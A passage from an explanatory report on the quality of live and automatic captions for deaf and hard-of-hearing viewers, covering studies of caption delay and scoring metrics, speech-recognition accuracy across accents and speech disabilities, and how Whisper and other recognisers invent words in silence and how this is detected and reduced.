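The researchers suggested four possible reasons for this. Viewers might have associated the scrolling roll-up style with bad live captions, had trouble reading English or been affected by the lack of sound. Rev.com's captions might have been worse than its competitors'. To check, the team designed a larger study with 54 DHH and 17 hearing participants. They showed captions in both the roll-up and pop-on styles, restored the sound, gave participants an English test and added captions from a second company, 3PlayMedia. They also removed the delay from the live captions.

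None of the four reasons explained the complaints. Neither the caption style nor the company made a significant difference to the quality ratings. English test results had little connection with the ratings, although nearly all the participants considered themselves strong readers. Viewers clearly preferred professional captions to live ones, so they could tell the two apart. But they reported errors, delays and other problems even in the professional captions, which were timed to match the sound.

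The viewers' comments describe problems that WER and ACE2 do not measure. Some viewers could not tell who was speaking, and some said the captions covered a headline or the score of a match. One deaf viewer stopped reading during a fast scene to watch the action. Some preferences conflicted. One person wanted smaller text because the captions hid the picture, while another found the captions too small to read.

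In this study, WER had a correlation of −0.36 with the ratings of pop-on captions and −0.44 with those of roll-up captions. ACE2 had stronger correlations, at −0.63 and −0.53. Some clips strayed far from the overall trend. A Fox clip with a WER of 51.9% averaged a rating of 5.38 in the pop-on style, while another Fox clip with a WER of 22.2% averaged 2.43. Only about eight people rated each version of a clip, so one or two unusual opinions could change the average considerably. Thompson and colleagues suggest that their larger sample may be why they found a much stronger correlation for WER.

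### The effect of delay

In the 2026 study, delay lowered the average rating by 1.43 points for the broadcast captions and 0.39 points for the ASR captions, but the broadcast captions were much later. Dividing each drop by the average delay gives a loss of roughly 0.2 points per second for both kinds, so viewers seem to have been about equally patient with both. Broadcast clips with longer delays generally lost more points, with a correlation of −0.55.

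ASR's advantage in realistic conditions (4.81 against 3.66) therefore came almost entirely from speed, which none of the three scores reflects.

When captions were delayed, one participant saw people reacting or cheering, tried to work out why, and missed what came next in the programme. Another would rather have incomplete captions on time than better ones that lag behind. A third found captions with mistakes easier to follow than late ones, unless a large part was missing.

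The ASR captions in the study were either in sync or two seconds late, so the study can't show how much delay is acceptable. One participant put the limit at about a second. Thompson and colleagues still think reducing delay is an easier way to improve captions than raising accuracy. They recommend checking every stage between the captioner and the television set, since encoding and transmission can add delay.

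### Viewers with some hearing

Hard-of-hearing viewers rated late broadcast captions two points lower than the same captions in sync, while deaf viewers' ratings fell less. When captions lag, people who listen while they read have to reconcile the words they hear with different words on the screen. One participant described giving up on late captions and relying on sound, despite knowing it was unreliable. The BBC found a similar difference between viewers who used their hearing and those who did not.

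Viewers who can hear the audio also notice caption errors more easily. In the 2024 study, hearing participants complained more than DHH participants about errors in the live captions when comparing them with the professional captions.

Any average rating therefore depends on who takes part. In the 2026 study, 72% of participants used American Sign Language, and hard-of-hearing people and non-signers were underrepresented. A sample with more hard-of-hearing viewers would probably have shown a larger effect of delay. Age made a smaller difference, but participants under 35, who have had YouTube's automatic captions for most of their teenage and adult lives, liked ASR more than older participants did, mainly when the captions were in sync.

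### Verbatim or edited captions

WER counts every paraphrase as an error, while NER does not penalise one that keeps the meaning. Which approach is fairer depends partly on whether viewers want every word. Most participants in the 2024 study were comfortable with the caption speed, but a substantial minority found the captions had too much text or moved too fast. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that deaf viewers mainly want to enjoy a programme, and care less about a full transcript if reading it means missing the picture.

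Other experiments give mixed results on whether less caption text helps viewers. The Gallaudet team used a language model to shorten captions for people who might find verbatim text overwhelming. According to Thompson and colleagues, slowing the video and keeping every word helped more than shortening the captions, but a live broadcast can't be slowed for long without falling behind. They also cite research on fast sports in which DHH viewers understood the game better with fewer captions.

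Editing takes time, which makes the choice between verbatim and edited captions harder for live television. Kuhn and colleagues found that DHH users preferred verbatim captions with a short delay to edited captions with a longer one, but still appreciated human editing if it added only a little delay.

Some cuts are meant to help the reader, but when a captioner falls behind and skips a sentence, viewers lose information. Skipped sentences were one of the most common NER errors in the broadcast captions.

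### Self-rated understanding

Viewers in the 2026 study generally rated their understanding higher than the quality of the captions might suggest. When captions were in sync, the average ratings were 5.65 for broadcast captions and 5.70 for ASR captions. Delay lowered them to 4.74 and 5.49, respectively. Ratings of quality and understanding had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.97 in the 2024 pilot.

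Neither study tested understanding with questions about the clips. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge the difference between reported and tested understanding, but argue that research centred on DHH people should put the viewer's experience first. That is a good reason to take complaints seriously, though it helps less when viewers don't complain because they haven't noticed a mistake. A deaf viewer who reads "ten bags of flour" instead of "two" may report perfect understanding. The rating would then differ from the NER score because the caption misled the viewer.

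This could be another reason for the weak correlations with ASR, if ASR mistakes more often look like normal sentences. The study didn't include factual questions, so it can't show whether that is the case, and the similar ratings for broadcast and ASR captions don't prove that viewers received the same information from both.

### Broadcasters' claims and the risk of chasing a score

Broadcasters and captioning companies argue that ASR is already the better choice. *For Captioning, AI Is Already Winning Against The Humans*, an article in the television trade publication TVNewsCheck, describes ASR as more accurate than stenographers and up to twice as fast. A NewsLab article puts its accuracy at 98% and its delay at about three seconds, and adds that fewer people are qualifying as stenographers while broadcasters produce more programmes. TVNewsCheck's *Automated Captioning Leaps Forward, Improving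 Its Business Case* reports that small stations use ASR to caption more programmes for less money.

The Gallaudet results support the claim about speed. Whether they support the claim about accuracy depends on the metric. Four of the 70 ASR clips reached a NER score of 98, but none reached 98% accuracy in the sense of a 2% WER, and the best had a WER of 2.2%. In *Assessing the Quality of Live Captions*, AppTek reported four tests on Canadian local news in October 2019, with NER scores above 97 but just below the pass mark. In the Gallaudet study, the company's captions averaged about 96.5 on the 12 news clips and 94.34 overall. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those from the Canadian tests, because NER guidelines differ between countries.

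Romero-Fresco and Fresno warned in 2023 that even automatic captions with a passing score gave viewers a much worse experience than human captions. The viewers at Gallaudet did not find automatic captions much worse when both kinds were in sync. Thompson and colleagues ask whether the poor reputation of automatic speech recognition among deaf and hard-of-hearing people is now partly habit.

Broadcasters have been less keen on scores as a legal requirement. NAB (2019), the American broadcasters' association, argued that numerical standards for live captions were unreasonable because they would not stop people from making mistakes. Thompson and colleagues accept that scores could hold broadcasters and captioning companies to account, but they worry about the score becoming the goal. They call this "value capture", drawing on *The Score*, a 2026 book by C. Thi Nguyen, which argues that metrics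 narrow what people value. For example, a company that had to meet only a WER target could improve its score by delaying captions for several seconds to correct them, which would leave many viewers worse off.

They suggest using scores to measure progress towards a complete record of the programme, with every word and detailed information about speakers and sounds. Each viewer's television or software could then adapt that record, for instance by shortening or moving the text. There is some demand for this, as nearly half of the participants moved the captions and most changed the text size or line length. The industry would first need new technical standards for sending the extra information to viewers' devices.

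## How accurate are automatic captions now, and for which speakers and settings?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) now gets about one word in 85 wrong when someone reads a book aloud in a quiet room, but it can get one in three wrong in a meeting. Error rates also vary widely between speakers and are often highest for people with disabilities that affect speech.

### Lectures in 2023

In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (June 2023), Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues compared eleven services, mostly on university lectures. They used 90 three-minute YouTube clips: 30 by native English speakers, 30 by people who speak English as a second language, and 30 in German. They added 30 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that researchers have used as a standard test since 2015.

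The conditions were close to ideal. Each clip had a single presenter, reasonable sound and no audience questions, and the researchers avoided strong accents. The average word error rate (WER) was 7.0% for native English speakers, 10.2% for second-language speakers and 15.3% for German. On the native English lectures, WER ranged from 2.9% for OpenAI's free Whisper model to 20.1% for Google. Whisper may have had a slight advantage, because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting its output.

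The averages hide a much wider range. Across services and English clips, the WER for a single clip ran from 0% to 53.8%.

Live transcription was less accurate. On the English recordings, the average error rate was 9.4% when a service received the whole file and 10.9% when it received the audio as a stream. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that companies use smaller, faster models for live work. The difference matters because deaf people most need automatic captions at live events, but it was much smaller than the difference between the best and worst services.

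### Quiet rooms, noisy rooms and meetings

Speech recognisers now make very few errors on clean read speech. The first models tested on LibriSpeech, in 2015, had a WER of about 13%. The results in Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) work out at about 1.2% on LibriSpeech's easier recordings and 2.2% on its harder ones. These are the company's own measurements, but other leading systems are within a few tenths of a point. *Position* (2026) describes the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking created partly because most tests of recognisers use short English recordings. The leaderboard also covers long recordings and other languages.

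The effect of background noise depends on its type and loudness. *Oído* (2026), which describes a recogniser that runs on a five-dollar chip, reports that car noise added less than 0.3 points to the recogniser's WER. Kitchen and living-room noise added one or two points, and noise from a cafeteria, where other people were talking, added 4.7 to 6. In tests for *Pisets* (2026), a Russian system for lectures and interviews, Whisper's WER rose from 9.3% with quiet noise to 24.1% with noise almost as loud as the speaker.

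Recordings from real places combine several such problems. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports a WER of 14.2% on 719 English clips from noisy environments, measured by the recognizer's own developers. For telephone calls in English, *Responsible ASR* (2026) reports a WER of about 28% for freely available models. The models made more errors on customers' speech than on that of the agents they were calling, probably because the agents sat in quiet offices.

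Meetings are harder still. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compares seven recognisers on meeting audio, with these results:

| Recogniser | WER, clean | Missing words, clean | WER, noisy | Missing words, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 30.4% | 13.7% | 35.8% | 18.8% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 31.7% | 22.9% | 50.3% | 41.7% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 31.9% | 25.8% | 39.7% | 31.8% |
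| Parakeet TDT | 32.7% | 25.3% | 42.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 33.1% | 23.8% | 43.4% | 32.5% |
| WhisperX | 37.2% | 31.3% | 45.9% | 37.6% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 39.3% | 32.4% | 47.0% | 37.9% |

Missing words made up more than two thirds of the errors for every recogniser except ElevenLabs'. Deaf readers may notice a wrong word if it makes no sense, but they often can't tell from the screen that a sentence is missing.

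Live software often uses a separate program to detect speech and discards audio in which it detects none, so words can be lost before the recogniser processes them. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed dictation to eleven systems and found that Zoom and two AssemblyAI models left out 26–28% of whispered words, while seven others left out at most 3%. Qwen3-ASR lost 32% until the researchers relaxed the speech detection in their own set-up, which cut the loss to 6% and showed that a setting outside the recogniser can remove a large part of what someone says. Most of the English results come from one person reading scripts, so the percentages may not hold for other quiet speakers.

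### Progress since 2023

These tests used different recordings, so comparing their error rates with the 2023 figures is a poor way to measure progress. Comparing older and newer models on the same audio is more useful.

WhisperX, which had a WER of 37.2% on the clean meetings, is built around Whisper large-v2, the model that had a WER of 2.9% on native English lectures in 2023. The two tests ran the model differently and scored it on different material, but its fall from first place to sixth shows that newer recognisers have improved. The best of them still had a WER of 30.4%, so moving from lectures to meetings made far more difference than several years of development.

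The gain is similarly small for people with speech disabilities. In a 2026 test of their speech, described below, Whisper large-v3, released in late 2023, had a WER of 14.4%, and the best of the 25 models tested had 13.4%.

### Accents and dialects

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer speech recognisers are fairer to people with different accents. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. For each set, they measured the gap in word error rate (WER) between a standard American or British accent and the accent with the highest average WER.

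The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and American English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those the newest systems lost most of the earlier gains. In the other, the system that did best with Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

Because the researchers chose the worst-served accent in each set, people with other accents would usually see a smaller gap. Progress was also uneven because the systems came from different companies with different aims. For people whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, the WER rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and the next system in the series, Meta's MMS, which was built to cover more than a thousand languages. Whisper users would not have received MMS as an update, but a broadcaster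 or university that changes supplier could see a similar rise, and would get little warning of it from an average dominated by American voices.

In the best-known study of racial differences, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognisers. The recognisers' average word error rate was 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans, according to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the recognisers struggled mainly with pronunciation.

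Scott and colleagues tested four commercial services on word lists read by 16 people from Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups. The average word error rate (WER) was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Chicano and Chicana speakers. IBM's service had the same WER, 21%, for African American and white speakers. The paper appeared in 2025, but the researchers ran the services in 2022, so the results do not show how commercial products perform now.

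The most recent successor is *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, November 2026), which examined which features of African American English cause the errors. It tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. Even the best model had a word error rate of 28.5%. The study can't show whether the 2020 gap between Black and white speakers has closed, because all five models were small or old and there were no white speakers for comparison.

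Dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes", mostly affected recognition of the word itself and raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most about three points. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", had a larger effect on the WER. Some of those errors may be harmless to a caption reader, since writing "She is happy" adds a word without changing the meaning, although it still misquotes the speaker. Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these two speech features did not consistently shrink.

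### Speakers with disabilities

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech, for example because of Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 models on 11,218 recordings from 437 people. The best overall, Qwen3-ASR, had a WER of 13.4%, but the result depended heavily on the speaker's condition:

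| Condition | Speakers | Recordings | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7,504 | 7.3% |
| ALS, a form of motor neurone disease | 70 | 1,594 | 17.6% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 358 | 22.7% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 1,762 | 33.3% |

Severity, as rated by clinicians, mattered even more. The WER was 4.4% at the mildest level, 35.7% at the third and 73.6% at the fifth, though the last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten recordings. The overall average looks fairly good because the two mildest levels made up 86% of the recordings. The scoring was also lenient, since it capped each recording's WER at 100% and used whichever of two reference transcripts fitted better. Telling the models a speaker's diagnosis did not reliably help, but further training on similar voices roughly halved one model's WER.

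For people who stutter, the error rate depends on what the captions are supposed to show. If someone says "I I want to, um, go", the captions could keep every repetition or show only "I want to go". Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored eleven models both ways on 3,430 samples from interviews. The lowest word error rate was 13.9% against the intended words and 17.2% against a transcript with every repetition. The model that did best against the transcript with repetitions ranked fifth against the intended words.

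Most caption readers probably want the intended words, but people who stutter may not want software to edit their speech without asking. They have asked for more control over whether transcripts keep the stutter, according to *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026). Errors can also change the meaning, whether the transcript keeps the stutter or removes it. One model transcribed "You're you're you're a bully" as "you're bullied", and another transcribed it as "your your bullet".

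Few recent figures cover deaf people's own speech. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes speech recognisers as consistently worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) speakers, because developers train most commercial models on fluent speech from people without disabilities. DHH speakers' rhythm, articulation and intonation may all differ from that speech. In a meeting of deaf and hearing people, captions may therefore work reasonably well for a deaf person reading what hearing colleagues say, but fail when that person replies aloud.

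There is also little evidence on older voices. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2023 finding from the captioning company Speechmatics that errors were lowest for speakers aged 28 to 36 and highest for those aged 60 to 81. A company's test from 2023 is weak evidence about captions now, particularly since older people often have illnesses that affect speech.

Synthetic voices from speaking devices seem to have had even less attention. Teleki and colleagues know of no speech-quality measure designed for people who use these devices, and report that other people often have trouble understanding the devices in conversation. Listeners' difficulty doesn't establish how well a recogniser would caption the voices. The device already has the exact text, so it may be better to skip recognition and have the meeting software display that text directly, if the two can exchange it.

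### Captions at the doctor's

Hughes, Wu and colleagues tested live captions in a clinic for their 2026 pilot study, *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*. Ten deaf or hard-of-hearing adults talked about back pain, headaches and high blood pressure with medical students who played doctors and wore surgical masks. Two tablets on the table showed captions from Google's speech recogniser to both speakers.

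The word error rate (WER) in each conversation ranged from 12.2% to 22.8%. Participants nevertheless trusted the captions in 26 of 29 conversations and were satisfied with them in 22. They valued being able to follow a masked doctor without the strain of lip-reading. One said, "I felt confident nothing important was missed." The WER across that person's conversations was 13.1%, or about one error for every eight words.

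Many of those errors may have been trivial, but the participant had no way of knowing. The researchers did not test whether patients had understood the medical information. They acknowledge that the system tended to misrecognise medical terms, which it had not been adapted to handle. One participant wondered how well it would recognise more complex terms in a real appointment.

The pilot was also limited because most participants were used to captions and the scripted complaints were common ones. The researchers scored only the doctors' speech, so the error rates don't show whether a doctor could rely on captions of a deaf patient's replies. The study is good evidence that patients want captions in clinics, but it doesn't show that these captions are safe for discussing a prescription.

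### Names, numbers, negations and people talking at once

Recognisers often get names wrong because they favour common words. In the stuttering test, "Callier Center" became "Calgary center" in one transcript and "cali or centers" in another. Drug names and technical terms cause the same problem because they appear rarely or never in the training data.

Some services let the user supply a list of expected words. In the 2023 lecture test, such lists lowered the average WER only from 8.6% to 8.1%, a difference that could have been due to chance. But some names and technical terms appeared only when the service had the list, and these may be the words a student most needs. No service recognised every word on the lists.

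Numbers are common words, but context often doesn't show which one was said. A speech recogniser can use the rest of a sentence to choose between "flour" and "flower", but in "Take fifteen milligrams", "fifty" would also be plausible. The two numbers differ mainly in stress and a final "n".

Negations are short and often unstressed. In "I can't tell you", the "t" of "can't" runs into the next word, so in many accents only the vowel clearly distinguishes it from "can". Errors in negations are worse than errors in other short words, as with the nurse's missing "not", though they may be no more common.

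When two people speak at once, their voices mix in the recording. Most recognisers produce a single line of text, so they drop one person's words or jumble the two together. This probably explains many of the missing words in the meeting test. It also explains why cafeteria noise did more harm than car noise. A steady rumble is easy to tell from a voice, but the recogniser may also transcribe a conversation at the next table.

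### What captions leave out

Captions without speaker labels can be hard to follow even when every word is right. Suppose the captions of a meeting read "Should we cancel the order? Yes. No, wait until Friday." A deaf person may not know whether the manager said "Yes" or "No", while a hearing colleague would.

Captioning software labels speakers by grouping stretches of audio that seem to come from the same voice, a process called diarisation. Somebody still has to match the resulting labels, such as "Speaker 1", to names. Grouping is easier on video calls where each person has a separate microphone than in a conference room where one microphone records everyone. Short replies such as "yes" give the software little sound to compare, and overlapping voices may not fit any one group.

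Automatic captions also miss tone, so "Great, another meeting" looks the same whether the speaker is sincere or sarcastic. Teleki and colleagues note that speech systems often separate words from vocal cues such as emotion, and that developers routinely leave sounds other than words out of the recordings used to train and test recognisers. A recogniser trained this way is unlikely to output "[laughter]", "[tense music]" or "[fire alarm]", even though a person who can't hear the alarm needs that caption more than the words around it.

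Kuhn and colleagues point out that common scores don't measure several qualities that people in focus groups considered as important as the accuracy of the words.

### Why an average says little about one meeting

The speakers in the 2023 lecture test averaged 148 words a minute. At that speed, an hour of speech contains nearly 8,900 words, and a WER of 5% means about 440 errors, or seven a minute. If most of these errors are missing articles and misspelled endings, the lecture is still easy to follow.

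Now suppose the lecture is about entropy, and the captions show "and trophy" all 60 times the lecturer says the word. Each mistake counts as one substitution and one insertion, so the 60 mistakes add only 1.4 points to the WER. The student can't tell what the lecture is about, but the WER is still better than many services' averages.

The best service on average may also be the wrong choice for a particular speaker. Seven services each had the lowest WER on at least one of the 30 native English lectures. Public rankings combine even more varied material. Teleki and colleagues criticise the Open ASR Leaderboard for averaging results from many unrelated tests, since the average may not match any situation in which people use the software. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) instead scores accented, emotional, noisy and conversational speech separately, which gives buyers more information for choosing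 a service.

Even a separate accuracy score for noisy rooms can't account for a particular lecturer's accent, the room's echo or the microphone's position. A university could learn more by recording ten minutes in the room where the lecture will be held and checking the names, numbers and technical terms in the captions by hand. The recording should include audience questions, because a microphone clipped to the lecturer may barely pick up a student at the back.

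## When do captions contain words nobody said?

Captions are most likely to contain words nobody said when the software receives silence, music or noise instead of clear speech. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's Whisper added such words to its transcripts of about one in 70 short recordings. Newer recognisers also add words, and these errors barely affect the word error rate (WER).

### Mishearings and hallucinations

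*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives "orchestra violence" as an example of a mishearing. The phrase makes little sense but sounds like "orchestra violins", so a reader can probably work out what the speaker said.

Hallucinated text has no link to the sound of the recording. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, told their annotators to mark any text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the recording. In one of Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", which contains ordinary mishearings, and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

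Readers can see that garbled text is wrong, but the sentence about the mixing bowl is grammatical and fits the topic. The words around a hallucination are often accurate too, which gives readers more reason to trust it. Hallucinations are also hard to detect with software. Barański and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how surprising each transcript was, and this did little better than chance at identifying transcripts with hallucinations.

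### Why silence can turn into sentences

Whisper's two main parts are an encoder, which turns the sound into numbers, and a decoder, which calculates the probability of each possible next word. One of the decoder's options at every step is a marker that ends the text.

When someone clearly says "flour", the sound makes most other words very unlikely. A long pause rules out almost no words, so the decoder's word probabilities come mainly from the text it saw in training. If it picks "Thank", "you" becomes likely, followed by "for watching". For silence, the decoder should choose the end marker immediately and output no text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that this is what Whisper does worst, because its training rewarded it for writing fluent text. OpenAI, quoted by the news site The Decoder, attributes the invented words to the models trying to predict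 the next word and transcribe the audio at the same time.

The training material probably makes this worse. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings with existing transcripts, many of which only loosely matched the sound. A subtitle file may show a translator's name or "Thanks for watching" over the closing music, and a network trained on enough of these files can learn to associate the music with those words. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports that Whisper added "Subtitles by..." and a name to the end of an interview.

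The decoder can also get stuck in a loop, because once a phrase has appeared twice, it becomes more likely to appear again. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) blanked out 30% of the audio in about 26,000 recordings. A small version of Whisper added 51,797 words that weren't in the reference transcripts, and 86% of them were repetitions. A recogniser without a language model produced almost no loops, which suggests that they start in the decoder. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) examined 640 attention heads in Whisper, small components that select what information to use. Intervening in just one of them reduced repetition by 78.1% on recordings prone to it.

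However, recognisers that stop following the audio don't always produce believable text. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed the last stage of the encoder in two other recognisers. The output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention. Those recognisers are of different types from Whisper and probably depend less on predicting text.

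### The "Careless Whisper" study

Koenecke and colleagues cut interviews with 437 Americans into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to speak. The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. Hallucinated text often changed between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the correct text, then checked those by hand.

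They found hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. This is probably an undercount, because the method missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs.

The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. Of all the hallucinated transcripts, about 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority such as a newsreader or linked to a website. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. In one case, a speaker described a cat being rescued from a tree, and Whisper added a sentence about people fondling a woman.

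Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed to hallucinations. For speakers with aphasia, an average of 41% of each segment contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. But within each group, segments with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia). Ginjala and colleagues later tested the idea more directly by inserting silence into recordings. For speakers with an accent from England, adding silence equal to 75% of the recording's length raised Whisper large-v3's WER from 7.7% to 30.4%. Added silence barely affected two newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen.

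When the *Careless Whisper* researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Random variation can't explain a drop that large, since the earlier figures imply that about 125 of the segments had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute the drop to an update to Whisper in late November. They also reran 250 segments from the full set and found one new hallucination.

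The researchers chose the 187 segments because Whisper had failed on them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable hallucinations on these segments, but another recogniser might fail on different ones. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

### How often do newer recognisers hallucinate?

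Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in all seven models they tested, including three from Nvidia. Two people checked each of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls, and a third settled disagreements. The share of clips with a hallucination ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2. These rates are far higher than a user would normally see, because the researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed.

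Many of the hallucinations were short, ordinary phrases. On average, a model's ten most common, such as "you", "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its hallucinations. But a language model that graded severity put more than a quarter of every model's hallucinations in the worst category, for text that contradicted or changed the meaning.

Invented words are much more common in captions for some types of recording than for others. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted the clips whose transcripts had a long loop, or words where a voice detector found no speech. The rate was 54.7% for YouTube clips with heavy background noise, 2.9% for meetings and 0.01% for carefully prepared read speech. One collection of podcasts and YouTube videos had a rate of only 0.4%, because its creators had cut out the parts without speech. Many standard tests use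 recordings prepared this way, whereas live captioning software may also receive applause and theme music.

The definition matters almost as much. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates between 0.003% and 1.8% for recognisers built on large language models. It counts only transcripts that are more than 50% longer than the correct text and share no words with it. The mixing-bowl transcript would not qualify, because it shares "the" and "bread" with the correct text.

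Evidence is mixed on whether using a large language model as the decoder increases hallucinations, though its skill at continuing text could make it add words. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low hallucination rates for Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral on parliamentary speeches, but rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls. In Ginjala and colleagues' test with blanked-out audio, Qwen3-ASR added 1,353 words, compared with 51,797 for the small Whisper model. Two Granite models, which also use large language models, added 7,689 and 10,187 words, about half of them repetitions. Granite compresses the sound heavily before passing it to the language model, which the researchers think causes the repetition.

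Newer versions aren't always better. On Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 added words equal to 9.6% of those spoken, compared with 1.5% for the smaller Whisper medium. Most of the added words were repeated phrases or small grammatical words, but large-v3 also turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens".

### Why word error rate hides the problem

Suppose a 2,000-word transcript has 100 errors, for a WER of 5%. If the recogniser then adds a ten-word sentence that nobody said, the errors rise to 110 and the WER to 5.5%. Ten missing articles would raise the WER by the same amount, although the invented sentence might wrongly attribute a disease to a patient. The NER score would barely change either, since one serious error in a text this long lowers it by about 0.05 points.

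Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in clips with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. Loops, by contrast, can greatly raise the average WER. In Zolkepli's tests, one version of Whisper had a WER of 60.7% on Malaysian speech, but 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips that had long loops. A buyer who saw only the overall average would think the recogniser was unusable, although it did much better on nearly all of the clips.

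### Detecting hallucinations

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting Whisper's hallucinations in the earnings-call clips. A program that compared each transcript with the correct text found 74% of the hallucinations, though nearly half of its warnings were false. Nobody has the correct text during a live meeting. Without it, the program's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 62.8% to 37.7%, and a large language model's fell from 58.7% to 32.8%.

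The most promising method for detecting hallucinations without a correct transcript examined the internal values of Whisper's decoder during transcription. It found 67% of the hallucinations in the test clips, and 58% of its warnings were right. Whisper's own confidence measures did much worse, with an F1 score of 23.6%. But the test clips had far more hallucinations than ordinary speech. If the detector had the same false alarm rate on recordings like those in *Careless Whisper*, where 1.4% contained hallucinations, about nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

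Another way to detect invented text is to compare the output of two recognisers. The *Careless Whisper* results suggest this would catch many long inventions, but it is less suited to short ones because both recognisers could produce the same words nobody said. Barański and colleagues tested seven models and found thirteen words and phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", among the hallucinations of all seven. Recognisers also disagree when one mistakes a spoken word for another, so a disagreement doesn't always indicate a hallucination. Even on the clips where the seven models disagreed most, they hallucinated less than a third of the time on average.

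### Preventing them

The simplest fix is to run a voice detector first and send only speech to the recogniser. This removes many of the silences that cause hallucinations, but a strict detector also removes quiet speech, as Mansoor and colleagues found with whispered dictation. Voice detection also can't prevent hallucinations in the middle of speech, like those in the earnings calls.

Software can also delete known phrases such as "thank you for watching". This works well only if the recording is known to be silent, because people sometimes say them.

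Retraining changes the recogniser itself. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful hallucinations on the *Careless Whisper* recordings. Ten of the recordings did produce loops, which the developers removed by deleting words that lasted less than a twentieth of a second. The same model's 21.4% on the earnings calls was the lowest of the seven but still left much to fix.

Developers often retrain a recogniser on noise paired with an empty transcript. Zolkepli argues that this can train it to output no text even when people are speaking. He therefore added artificial recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to produce when nobody has said them, so that the model would learn to write "thank you for watching" only when somebody said it. The table compares his best model with the original and with a version that the Malaysian developer Mesolitica had trained on non-speech audio.

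| Model | Invented words in silence | Invented words in other clips without speech | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Mesolitica's version | 16.7% | 8.5% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's version | 2.4% | 47.8% | 82.7% |

The 99.9% is so high because most of those clips came from a search for recordings on which Whisper had failed. Mesolitica's model also specialises in Malay, while the spoken phrases were in 83 languages, so its silence training may not be the only reason it missed so many. Zolkepli's own experiments are better evidence because he trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. Adding the phrases reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved recovery in 32. But every retrained model did worse than the original on a test of 58 languages, so a captioning company would need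 to check that a retrained model still worked for all its customers.

### Medical transcription

OpenAI's paper introducing Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), lists repeat loops and "complete hallucination" among the model's limitations. The company also advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", according to Fortune (2024).

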